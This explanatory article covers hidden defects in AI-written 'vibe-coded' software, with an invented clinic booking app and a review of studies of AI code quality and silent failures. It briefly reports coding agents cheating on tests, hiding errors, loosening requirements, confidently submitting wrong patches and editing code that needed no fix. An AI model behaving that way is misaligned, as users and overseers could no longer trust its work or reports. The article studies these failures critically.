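# Subtle and Obvious Defects in AI-Generated Software, and Why Users Distrust Vibe-Coded Products

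## What is vibe coding, and what makes a defect subtle?

Vibe coding is a way of building software in which a person describes a program in plain language to an AI and accepts the code the AI writes with little or no review. The person judges the program by running it, and if it does not do what they wanted, they tell the AI what went wrong and try again. The method relies on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and increasingly on coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and edit code over many steps with little supervision.

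Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI and later led AI work at Tesla, coined the term "vibe coding" on X on 2 February 2025. He described it as programming in which you "forget that the code even exists". He spoke his requests aloud to a coding tool called Cursor, accepted every change it proposed and stopped reading the diffs, which show the lines each change adds or removes. When an error message appeared, he pasted it back without comment, and that usually fixed the problem. When the AI could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". Every repair in this routine starts from something Karpathy could see, such as an error message or a sidebar with too much padding, so the routine misses bugs that have no visible symptoms.

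Professional developers also have AI write code, but most of what they do is AI-assisted programming, in which a developer designs, reviews and answers for the code. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, distinguish the two by who makes the decisions. An AI assistant fills in pieces of a system that people have designed, whereas in vibe coding the AI also chooses the application's structure and decides which users and inputs it should trust, often without human review. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, considers it ordinary software development if you reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and could explain it to somebody else, regardless of how much of it the AI wrote. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, notes that many programmers now let LLMs write all their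 code while still caring about its internal structure, and he calls this "agentic programming" to distinguish it from vibe coding. Karpathy now makes a similar distinction. The Malta Digital Skills and Jobs Platform quotes him in February 2026 describing professional work with agents as "agentic engineering", which needs "more oversight and scrutiny".

People do not keep to these distinctions. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources and found the term used for everything from no review at all to full testing and human inspection. Even Willison, who had drawn the line so firmly, wrote in May 2026, in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, that he no longer reviews every line his agents produce, including for production software, which real users depend on. He now treats an agent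 like another team in a large company, whose code he would open only when something broke. Studies of "vibe coding" therefore cover different practices, so it helps to check how much review the people in each study did. Karpathy's strict sense matters most for hidden defects, because when nobody reviews the code, the program's visible behaviour is the only evidence that it is right.

Both beginners and professionals vibe-code. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. Because the groups are the same size, the survey doesn't show which is most common among vibe coders. Non-developers cared most about being able to build software at all and novices about learning, while professionals more often vibe-coded for work. The only respondents who reported never checking the code before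 use were non-developers, while about 45% of professionals said they always check it. If that checking includes reading the code, Willison would not call their work vibe coding.

Vibe coders seem to build mostly web applications. Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, and 8,695 of them were web applications, of which 984 were live on the internet. The collection covers only two tools, Claude Code and Lovable, so the proportion elsewhere may be lower. Lovable reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) suggests that people choose web applications partly because a visual interface is laborious to write but easy to judge by looking at it. Some projects are small tools for one workplace.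 *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes an app for managing school trips that a non-programmer built entirely in Romanian.

### A booking app for a small clinic

In an invented example of the same size, the manager of a small clinic, who cannot program, asks an AI for a booking app. Patients pick a free slot on a web page, and the app enters them in the clinic's diary and texts them a reminder two hours before the appointment. The example is plausible, since *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) describes clinicians with little or no coding experience developing digital health apps. The manager tries the app one afternoon in January and later comes to rely on it, but the AI has left three defects in it.

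She finds one of them immediately, when the page that lists the day's appointments crashes and shows an error message. She pastes the message back to the AI, as Karpathy did, and a minute later the page works.

The next defect is a double booking. When a patient presses the button, the app checks whether the slot is free and, a few hundredths of a second later, writes the patient's name into it. If two patients press the button for Tuesday at 10:00 at almost the same instant, the app may check the slot for both before writing either name. It finds the slot free each time and books both patients. The receptionist will see both names in the diary when she next opens Tuesday's page. Programmers call this kind of defect a race condition, and usually fix it by making the database refuse a second booking for the same slot.

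The last defect concerns the reminders. When a patient books, the app works out when to send the text and stores that time in universal time (UTC), which does not shift with the seasons. It does the conversion using the clinic's offset from UTC on the day of booking. Suppose the clinic is in Britain, where winter time is the same as UTC. A patient books on a Friday in March for 10:00 the following Tuesday, and the clocks go forward on the Sunday in between. The reminder should go out at 8:00 on Tuesday, but the app has stored it as 8:00 UTC, which by then is 9:00 in the clinic. The patient gets one hour's notice instead of two. The diary still shows 10:00, no error message appears, and the patient doesn't know when the text was due. Reminders for bookings made after that Sunday are correct until autumn, when a few go out an hour early.

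### Rare defects and silent defects

Software engineers distinguish a fault, which is a mistake in the code, from a failure, which is the wrong behaviour that occurs when the program runs that code under certain conditions. The double-booking fault has been in the clinic's app since the day the AI wrote it, but it causes no failure until two patients are booked into the same slot. A fault can therefore escape attention either because it has not yet caused a failure or because nobody notices the failure, as with the late reminder.

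A *rare* defect seldom causes a failure, because only unusual inputs, timing or load trigger it. A *silent* defect gives no visible sign when something does trigger it. The two properties are independent, and a defect can have either or both:

| | Visible when triggered | Silent when triggered |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | The appointments page crashes whenever anyone opens it | The monthly summary counts cancelled appointments as kept, so every total is too high |
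| **Rare** | Two patients book the same slot at the same instant, and the diary shows both names | A reminder goes out an hour late after the clocks change |

The crash is an *obvious* defect because it is common and visible, so people see it the first time they use the software normally. The other three are *subtle*. A defect that nobody has discovered yet is *latent*, a term that describes what people know about the defect rather than what kind it is. The late reminder stops being latent once someone works out what is happening, but it is still rare and silent.

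Either property is enough to hide a defect. Let *p* be the share of uses that trigger the defect, and *v* the chance that somebody notices when it happens. Each use exposes the defect with probability *p* × *v*, and *n* independent uses expose it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *pv*)ⁿ. For the crash, *p* and *v* are both 1, so a single use reveals it. For the double booking, suppose that one booking in 2,000 collides with another and that the receptionist always notices. Twenty trial bookings have about a 1% chance of revealing the defect. The manager can't find it herself, because she is testing alone and a collision takes two people. For the monthly summary, *p* is 1, since every month in which someone cancels comes out wrong, but *v* may be close to zero because the wrong total doesn't look odd to her.

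A rare defect therefore shows up with enough use, and sooner when use is heavier. A clinic that takes 40 bookings a day will get its double booking after about ten working weeks, while a national service taking 400,000 a day would get 200 a day. Use alone does much less to expose a silent defect, because the wrong total can appear every month for years until somebody counts the diary by hand. Visibility also depends on who is looking. Each of the two double-booked patients sees a normal confirmation, and only the receptionist sees the clash.

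Fowler similarly writes that errors in LLM-written software "may not be manifest to the user". He adds that asking an LLM to improve one part of a program can introduce errors in other parts that should not change. If the manager tries the reminders successfully in January and asks for a new colour scheme in May, the reminders may no longer work, and she has no obvious reason to try them again. Researchers have measured how often AI-written programs go wrong silently, and the rate varies with the task.

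### Some words from testing

In programming, a *test* runs the software on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one, usually automatically. A *test oracle* is the source of the correct result, such as a written specification or a person who counts the appointments by hand. The *happy path* is the ordinary sequence of steps with valid inputs, which is what a demonstration shows and what the manager tried on her January afternoon. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a codebase. A *maintainer* is a person responsible for the codebase, who accepts (merges) or rejects the proposal.

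The crash happened on the happy path, and the error message served as the oracle. The double booking and the late reminder happen off the happy path. The monthly summary is on the happy path, but the manager has no oracle for it because nothing on the screen shows her what the total should be.

Vibe-coded software often has tests. In *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026) examined 335 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub whose creators had labelled them vibe-coded, and found test files in 52.8%. The figure was 57.0% among ordinary projects of similar size, age and popularity, a difference small enough to be chance, and around 90% among the most popular projects. The share is rising fast, reaching 72.2% for vibe-coded projects started in October and November 2026, probably in part because coding agents now often write tests without being asked. The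 count rests mainly on file and folder names, so it does not measure the quality of the tests. The clinic's app might well have a folder of passing tests, none of which checks what happens when two people book the same slot at once.

### Subtle is not the same as serious

A defect is subtle if it is hard to notice, however much harm it does. In the clinic, the late reminder is the subtlest of the three original defects and probably the mildest, because the patient still gets an hour's notice. The crash is impossible to miss, but it would have left the receptionist without the day's list if it had come back on a busy Monday. Whether subtle defects do more damage overall is an empirical question.

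A defect can be both. One live application that Deng and colleagues audited, a vibe-coded platform for a healthcare provider, exposed a large volume of customer information because of broken access control, the part of a program that determines who may see what. A customer who only looked up their own records would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

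## Does AI-written software have more defects than human-written software?

Code written by the AI tools of 2024 and 2025 probably had more defects than human-written code. Reviewers found more problems in AI-written changes than in human ones, including logic errors as well as untidy code. It is much less clear how the models of late 2026 compare with people, because the most demanding recent tests judge them by a maintainer's standard and include no human participants. Most of the evidence also comes from established open-source projects, where somebody reviews each change. The clinic manager builds a new application that nobody reviews, so none of these studies measures her situation directly.

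### Issues per pull request

For CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025), the company, which sells an AI tool for reviewing code, examined 470 pull requests from open-source projects on GitHub. It classed 320 as co-written with AI and 150 as human work, and sorted the issues in them into its own categories. The AI group had 10.83 issues per pull request and the human group 6.45, a ratio of about 1.7. For critical and major issues the ratio was between 1.4 and 1.7. CodeRabbit found no kind of mistake that only AI makes, but most kinds were more frequent in the AI group. The table adds the usual effect of each kind on somebody using the program:

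| Kind of issue | AI rate divided by human rate | Usual effect on a user |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and correctness | 1.75 | Wrong behaviour, sometimes with no error message |
| Error handling | Nearly 2 | Failures on unusual inputs |
| Concurrency and dependencies | About 2 | Failures that depend on timing or order |
| Security | 1.5 to 2, and at most 2.74 | Nothing until somebody exploits the flaw |
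| Excessive reading and writing of data | About 8, from few cases | Slowness |
| Readability | More than 3 | None |
| Formatting | 2.66 | None |
| Naming | Nearly 2 | None |

Some of the largest ratios are for readability and formatting problems, which no user would notice. But AI-written code also has more of the kinds of mistakes that cause subtle defects. The clinic's double booking is a concurrency error, and a missing input check does no harm until an unusual input arrives.

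CodeRabbit could not confirm who had written each pull request, so it looked for signs of AI co-authorship and assumed that pull requests without them were human. Some of the 150 "human" pull requests probably contain AI code, which would make the true difference larger. If a fifth of them were AI-written and averaged as many issues as the AI group, the purely human average would be about 5.4 issues instead of 6.45, and the AI average would be 2.0 times as high. The labels could also exaggerate the difference. Developers who take a few lines from an AI and check them carefully may leave no trace of it, so the AI group may consist mostly of people who relied on AI heavily.

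CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request, not per line of code. AI makes long changes easy to write, and a longer change has more room for issues, so length may explain part of the 1.7 ratio. CodeRabbit also used Poisson rate ratios, which assume that counts vary about as much as they would by chance alone. Pull requests with very many issues were much more common in the AI group, so its margins of error are too narrow unless it corrected for this extra variation.

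The company has an interest in the result, and its post ends by inviting readers to try its product. That doesn't make the counts wrong, but the company chose the categories and the labelling method. An "issue" is also something a reviewer could object to, and may never have caused a failure.

### What the literature reviews add

Academic studies are more mixed, partly because few compare AI with people. Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 empirical studies, mostly of older tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. They class four as comparative, but only one of those compares AI-written code with human-written code. The other three compare AI tools with each other or with an older automatic technique.

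Many of the other studies test AI code on short, self-contained puzzles like those programmers practise for job interviews. The AI often passed, but did worse on harder or less common puzzles. Asking for several solutions made it more likely that one was right, though the same prompt could produce different code each time. Code that worked was sometimes needlessly complex. Gəruslu and colleagues caution that a program can pass the tests and still be incorrect, so even the favourable results may overstate how often the code was right.

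Siddeeq and colleagues reviewed comparable empirical studies and classified the results on each outcome as favorable, unfavorable or mixed. Short-term productivity results were favorable in 34 of 55 studies and unfavorable in only three. For short-term defects, 15 of 26 studies had unfavorable results, nine had mixed results and two had favorable ones. Results for broader quality were mixed in 33 of 61 studies, with the rest split almost evenly between favorable and unfavorable. Long-term maintainability was worse in 15 of 19 studies. One repository study in the review found that automated code warnings rose by about 18% and code complexity by 39%, and that these increases lasted after the gain in speed had faded.

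The reviewers nevertheless rate the evidence on all four outcomes as weak. They treat an outcome as contested if any two comparable studies find effects in opposite directions, however many studies fall on each side. This strict rule probably understates how much the studies agree on productivity. Counting studies also doesn't show how large an effect is.

The gap in the long-term evidence is more serious. Five sources mention long-term defects, but none of the comparable studies among them has data on whether vibe coding made things better or worse. Short studies are the least likely to catch subtle defects, because these take time to appear.

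Much of the measured evidence also comes from outside vibe coding. Siddeeq and colleagues classify 87 outcome sources as being about vibe coding itself, and 34 of those contain measurements. Another 72 cover neighbouring subjects, such as benchmarks of models and agents, and 50 of those do. Researchers therefore rely largely on vibe coders' own reports to learn about their results.

Of 151 sources, 109 report incorrect or invented code, by far the most common complaint. Errors that build up over a long session as the AI loses track of earlier instructions appear in 34 sources, people accepting changes with minimal inspection in 31, and results that change with the exact wording of a prompt in 27. These figures show how many sources mention each problem. The review has no data on how often each one happens in use or how bad it is.

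### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Asking a project's maintainers whether they would merge a change is a stricter test than running the program. METR, which evaluates AI models, did this in March 2026 using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, an AI agent receives the code from before the fix and writes a patch (a set of changes), which an automated grader then tests.

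METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. Together they reviewed 296 AI pull requests for 95 of the issues. The automated grader had passed 265 of these pull requests. The agents ran on five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers accepted each pull request or requested changes, and gave their main reason, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

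Maintainers' judgements are noisy, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. The two differences imply that the grader passed about 58% of the average model's attempts, while the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says that maintainers would reject roughly half of the pull requests that pass the tests.

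The human baseline has only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR doesn't include this uncertainty in its margins of error. Running the adjustment at both ends of that range gives a gap of between 16 and 30 points, so the main finding still holds.

The maintainers' reasons for rejection were poor code quality, breaking other code, and failures of core functionality, where the patch had bugs or did not solve the reported problem. The mixture changed from model to model:

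- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found core failures in more of its passing patches.
- With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would previously have failed the grader now passed it and fell short only on code quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

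The core failures matter most for hidden defects because those patches passed every test but did not do their job, and it took someone who knew the project to notice.

METR does not claim to have compared AI and people on equal terms. The human patches had already been reviewed and revised before the projects merged them, whereas each agent had one attempt and no feedback. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks and might have recognised old patches from their own projects. Other conditions favoured the AI, since METR deleted leftover debugging files and told the maintainers not to penalise missing tests. The study shows that AI patches of that period were worse than finished human work, but it did not compare them with people's first drafts.

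It also leaves open whether the gap was growing. The maintainers' merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's pass rate (standard error 5.5), which is only weak evidence of a difference. Among models that were state of the art at their release, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence that the gap was growing.

### The models of 2026

FrontierCode, a benchmark made at Cognition, tests more recent models against a similar standard. Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks from their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each, and listed criteria for an acceptable change. Some criteria are tests of behaviour. Others check that the agent changed only what it needed to, or that its new tests fail on the old, broken code,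 as useful tests should. An LLM judges qualities such as readability.

Each criterion is either *blocking*, meaning that a maintainer would refuse the change if it failed, or non-blocking. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets:

score = *B* × (Σ *wᵢrᵢ*) / (Σ *wᵢ*)

Here *B* is 1 if the solution passes every blocking criterion and 0 if not, *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *rᵢ* is 1 if the solution meets it and 0 if not. Cognition averages five runs at each setting for how long the model reasons, and publishes the best average. Because no solution can score more than 1, a model's average score can't exceed the share of its solutions that pass all the blocking criteria. A score of 45% therefore means that at least 45% of the solutions, and probably somewhat more, were good enough to merge.

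FrontierCode scores depend heavily on which tasks are averaged. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8, then the leading model, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The scoring rules have also changed. In version 1.1, a run scores zero if the agent looked up sources containing the solution, according to *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities.

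Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, made the test harder again. Compared with version 1.1, its tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code. New thoroughness criteria check whether an agent asked to fix a bug in one part of a program also finds and fixes the same bug in a related part. Vibe coders depend on the agent to do this because they report only the symptom they see on the screen.

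| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

Each row gives one model's scores on two different tests, so the version 2.0 scores are lower because the tasks are harder. For the same reason, comparing Opus 4.8's 34.3% in June with Opus 5.5's 45.5% in October doesn't measure progress. Within version 2.0, the two leading models score well ahead of the rest, but a maintainer would still reject many of their changes. The table predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

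Like CodeRabbit, Cognition has a commercial interest in its own results. Its conclusion that software engineering by agents "remains far from solved" suits its business, because it sells a product meant to solve that problem. Lu and colleagues sensibly keep the tasks private so that models cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the blocking criteria are reasonable.

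*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested on office work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), so the result bears only indirectly on code.

### Difficulties in comparing AI with people

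In pull requests from real projects, developers choose which work to give to an AI. If they give it routine jobs, AI code will look better than it is. If they use it mainly for parts of a program they don't understand, AI code will look worse than it is, and they will also be less able to correct it. The survey by Fawzy and colleagues found that the amount of checking also varies with experience. The same model can therefore lead to quite different software depending on who uses it, and a single ratio for "AI code" averages over these differences.

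Maintainers' preferences are another problem, because a reviewer can reject code that works. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches, even though their own projects had previously merged them. They rated 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many rejections were over minor changes.

An example from Lu and colleagues shows how hard it can be to separate taste from defects. The task was to create one function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and wrote the remaining lines straight to the same output. The user sees the same text as with the maintainer's version, yet the code failed a blocking criterion and scored zero. The code has no defect today, but the maintainer had a reason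 for the requirement. If somebody later changes the function so that warnings go to a file, only the first line of each will arrive there, with no error to reveal the problem.

How much this matters depends on the project. In a library that hundreds of people edit, such traps cause failures. The clinic manager's app has no conventions to follow and no other programmers, so she may reasonably care only about what it does. For her, the logic, error-handling and concurrency rows in CodeRabbit's table are more informative than the overall ratio of 1.7. But when she asks the AI for changes, it will have to work with whatever structure it left behind.

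The human code used for comparison has defects too. While preparing version 2.0, Cognition often found unhandled edge cases in the open-source projects' own solutions, and the reference solution now differs from the original human patch in 80% of the tasks. In one case an AI agent discovered a security vulnerability in the original implementation, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. Neither the human nor the AI defect counts include defects that reviewers overlook. If AI code looks more polished than human code of the same quality, reviewers may miss more of its defects, and the published ratios of AI to human defects would then be too low.

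These studies also compare AI with experienced open-source contributors, but the clinic manager would not have hired one. Without AI, she would probably have kept a paper diary or a spreadsheet. Those have errors of their own, and no study here measures whether the app is better than they are.

### Is the gap closing?

Some practitioners think results like METR's are out of date. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens (the small units of text that models process) on practical tasks with GPT-6 Astra and described it as one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the new models with helping the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. These are judgements by early-access testers and a vendor, and neither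 includes a defect count. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0, but an engineer who can correct it along the way may find it extremely capable even if its first attempt often needs work.

The best numerical support comes from ordinary web development. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), writing on the website of the web framework Ruby on Rails, tested 17 models on 21 Rails tasks, with 63 runs per model. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of its 63 runs (92%) and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. Vibe coders mostly build web applications, so these tasks may be closer to their experience than a difficult change to a large library. But if an application took 20 such tasks and each independently had a 92% chance of success, the chance of getting all 20 right first time would be about 19%. Whether the failures matter depends on whether somebody notices them.

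METR says that better prompting and feedback could probably fix many of the problems with code quality and project standards, so the gap may not reflect a limit on what the models can do. This seems plausible for faults that a reviewer can point out, but feedback helps much less with faults that nobody has noticed.

Mollick (2026), who used Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, considers it as good as human experts at much of what people do on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he finds that its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors, "which makes it harder to describe" them. If the same is true of code, obvious defects are disappearing faster than subtle ones, and an afternoon of trying the software will catch a smaller share of the defects that remain. However, Mollick was judging many kinds of work and did not count defects in software.

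## How often does AI-written code run without error and give wrong results, and why?

Running without error is weak evidence that AI-written code is right. In each of three studies of programs and patches that looked finished, roughly 30% of the best model's output was wrong, as was more than half of the weakest model's. The tasks were more exacting than a typical booking page, so the rate for ordinary web applications is probably lower. Researchers have directly observed causes such as agents loosening a requirement, hiding errors and cheating on tests, but why the models do these things is mostly conjecture.

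### Safety calculators for building sites

Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, simulated people on a building site asking an AI for a safety tool. An LLM wrote 50 requests in the style of each of three personas. The safety manager uses technical terms and cites the regulation, the foreman is in a hurry and writes informally, and the worker leaves out numbers that the calculation needs. Uddin sent each request once to GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as stand-ins for the free versions of popular chatbots, which produced 450 Python scripts.

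Uddin ran each script for up to five seconds without user input, and so had instructed the models to fill in any missing information with realistic test values. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged each script on five yes-or-no questions, including whether its logic followed the rules of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator.

Of the 450 scripts, 384 ran without error and 174 of those had wrong safety logic. Uddin calls the ratio the *silent failure rate*:

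silent failure rate = (scripts that run without error but are wrong) / (scripts that run without error) = 174 / 384 = 45.3%

The 95% confidence interval runs from 40.3% to 50.4%. The rate differed between models:

| Model | Ran without error | Silent failure rate | Had error handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.7% | 56.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.3% | 41.4% | 21.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.0% | 35.3% | 23.3% |
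| All scripts | 85.3% | 45.3% | 16.0% |

GPT-4o-mini's scripts were the most likely to run and, when they ran, the most likely to be wrong. Uddin attributes Claude 3.5 Haiku's lower rate of wrong results largely to fewer of its scripts running, but having fewer scripts does not by itself lower a percentage. The rate would be lower if the scripts that crashed were mostly the difficult ones, which the study did not test.

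One of the errors came from a foreman's request for a phone tool to work out whether scaffold planks would break "with two guys on them". OSHA requires a scaffold to hold its own weight plus at least four times the intended load. GPT-4o-mini or one of its rivals (the published example does not name the model) produced a script that worked as follows:

1. The request gave neither the men's weight nor the strength of the planks, so the script assumed 180 pounds per man and a plank strength of 500 pounds.
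2. It calculated the load as 2 × 180 = 360 pounds.
3. It compared 360 with 500 and reported that the planks were safe for two people.

The rule requires 4 × 360 = 1,440 pounds, so the plank had about a third of the required strength. Under the rule it could carry only 125 pounds, less than the weight of one of the men. The script gives the wrong answer for every plank whose strength is between one and four times the load. The foreman would see a clear answer and correct arithmetic, and would notice the missing factor of four only if he already knew the rule.

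Another script gave the right answer for the wrong reason. A worker asked whether a guardrail was strong enough to lean on. The script assumed that the rail could withstand 500 newtons and that the worker weighed 687 newtons, and reported that the rail was too weak. That was correct, because OSHA requires guardrails to withstand 890 newtons. But the script never checked the rail against that requirement, and it would have approved the same rail for anyone lighter than about 51 kilograms. The silent failure rate therefore includes some scripts that gave a correct answer for the values they were run with.

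The 45% figure has several weaknesses. The judge had no copy of the regulations and relied on what it had learned in training. Two software developers graded 90 of the scripts and agreed closely with it (Fleiss' kappa was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), but neither was a safety specialist, so all three could have misunderstood a rule in the same way. The confidence interval treats the scripts as independent, although each request produced three of them. The models were also small and cheap, and newer ones have long since replaced them.

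The scripts contained invented values in 64.7% of cases for the safety manager persona, 82.0% for the foreman and 87.3% for the worker. Uddin had told the models to invent values, so these figures do not measure how often a model would do so unprompted. But the instruction was the same for every persona, so the differences show that vaguer requests left more for the model to fill in. The study reports the silent failure rate by model, not by persona, so it does not show whether vaguer requests also led to more wrong results.

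### Coding agents that submit wrong fixes

Uddin's models could not run their scripts before handing them over, but coding agents can. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) tested agents running on four models on 50 bugs from five Python projects in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark METR also used. Each model attempted each bug five times, for 1,000 runs in all. Mehta distinguishes the *submit rate*, the share of runs in which the agent handed in a patch, from the *resolve rate*, the share in which the patch passed the project's tests.

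| Model | Submit rate | Resolve rate | Wrong among submitted patches | Tasks with five wrong patches out of five | Silent semantic failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 33% | 7 of 50 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 56% | 19 of 50 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 29% | 4 of 50 | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 82% | 33 of 50 | 80% |

The fourth column follows from the two before it and is the closest equivalent to Uddin's silent failure rate. Mehta's own measure, in the last column, is different:

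silent semantic failure rate = 5 × (tasks on which all five runs submit a patch and none resolves the bug) / (all runs that do not resolve the bug)

GPT-5 had 19 such tasks, which account for 95 of its 139 unresolved runs, or 68%. This rate is the share of a model's failures that take this form, and does not measure how often the model fails. Gemini's rate is low because many of its failed runs produced no patch at all. On one task, all five runs read the same files repeatedly until they reached the 250-step limit, which wasted money but left no patch that could be mistaken for a fix.

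"Silent" also has a narrower meaning here than in the example of the clinic's late reminder. The failure is silent to someone who checks only whether the agent finished, but a person who tries the program again may well see that the original bug is still there. The study does not separate these cases from patches that fix the reported symptom but leave related ones or break something else. Its figures fit a vibe coder who believes the agent's report that the bug is fixed better than one who tries the feature again.

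The wrong patches for a task also resembled each other. Mehta measured the overlap between the pieces of code in them on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5 the overlap was 0.36 among the wrong patches for one task, against 0.05 among patches for different tasks. For Gemini it was 0.67 against 0.09. This comparison exaggerates the resemblance, since patches for different bugs usually edit different files and would have little in common anyway. It is more convincing that on almost every task, either all five runs succeeded or none did. If GPT-5 had had the same 44% chance of success on every run, it would have failed all five on about three of the 50 tasks, but it did so on 19. Some of that excess is because some bugs are harder than others. Still, running the agent again rarely helped, and getting the same answer five times was not evidence that the answer was right.

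In one case, the astronomy library Astropy converted a certain kind of array to another type whenever a user added it to a table. The correct fix was a four-line change that removed the conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning about it, taking 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 made the same mistake in seven steps.

Mehta tried two prompts to prevent such errors, and neither raised the resolve rate much. The first made the agent state its understanding of the bug and its plan before editing anything. Claude's resolve rate went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. The second made GPT-5 write and run a small failing test first, and its rate went from 44.4% to 44.0%. That prompt raised the rate by four to six points on three of the projects and lowered it by eight and ten points on the other two, where Mehta thinks writing the test used up effort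 the harder bugs needed. A vibe coder might spot a misunderstanding in a plain-language plan, but Mehta did not test this, and nobody read the agents' plans in the experiment.

### Fixing what is not broken

Mehta also tested what agents do when the bug is already gone. On ten of the tasks, he applied the correct fix before giving the agent the original bug report, so the right response was to change nothing. Each of the four models edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of its 50 runs. GPT-5 was the only one that often left the code alone, doing so in 40% of its runs.

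This was a small test, but *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea on 200 tasks with five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. The agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. They often did not try to reproduce the bug before patching it, and some changed the code even after finding that it worked. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason made little difference.

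The wording of the prompt mattered more. Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first barely changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone (65.5% of cases, against 65.0% without the instruction), while GPT-5.4 mini fell from 60.5% to 47.5%. When the prompt added that the agent could stop if there was nothing to fix, the figures rose to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 88.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Gloaguen and colleagues then tried the same prompt on 150 bugs that an earlier patch had failed to fix properly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left 81.3% of these alone, compared with 70.7% under the ordinary prompt, and GPT-5.4 mini left 93.6%, compared with 77.3%. The prompt made the agents less likely to change code in general and did not make them better at telling whether it worked.

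An unnecessary change is not always harmful, but it can break working code, and vibe coders may trigger such changes without knowing it. If the clinic manager misreads the diary and reports a booking error that does not exist, the agent may well "fix" it.

### Results from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated either Uddin's study or the main part of Mehta's with the models of late 2026. The closest study, published in October, tested trading programs. In *MintEval*, Wang, Wang and He (2026) generated artificial trading strategies from a library of rules, so that each had a reference program with known behaviour. An LLM rewrote each strategy as an informal message from a trader, and the model under test turned the message back into code. They ran both programs on the same bitcoin price history, with each program making a decision every 15 minutes. They counted a silent failure when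 a program ran without error but took the same position as the reference in fewer than 90% of the intervals in which either program was active.

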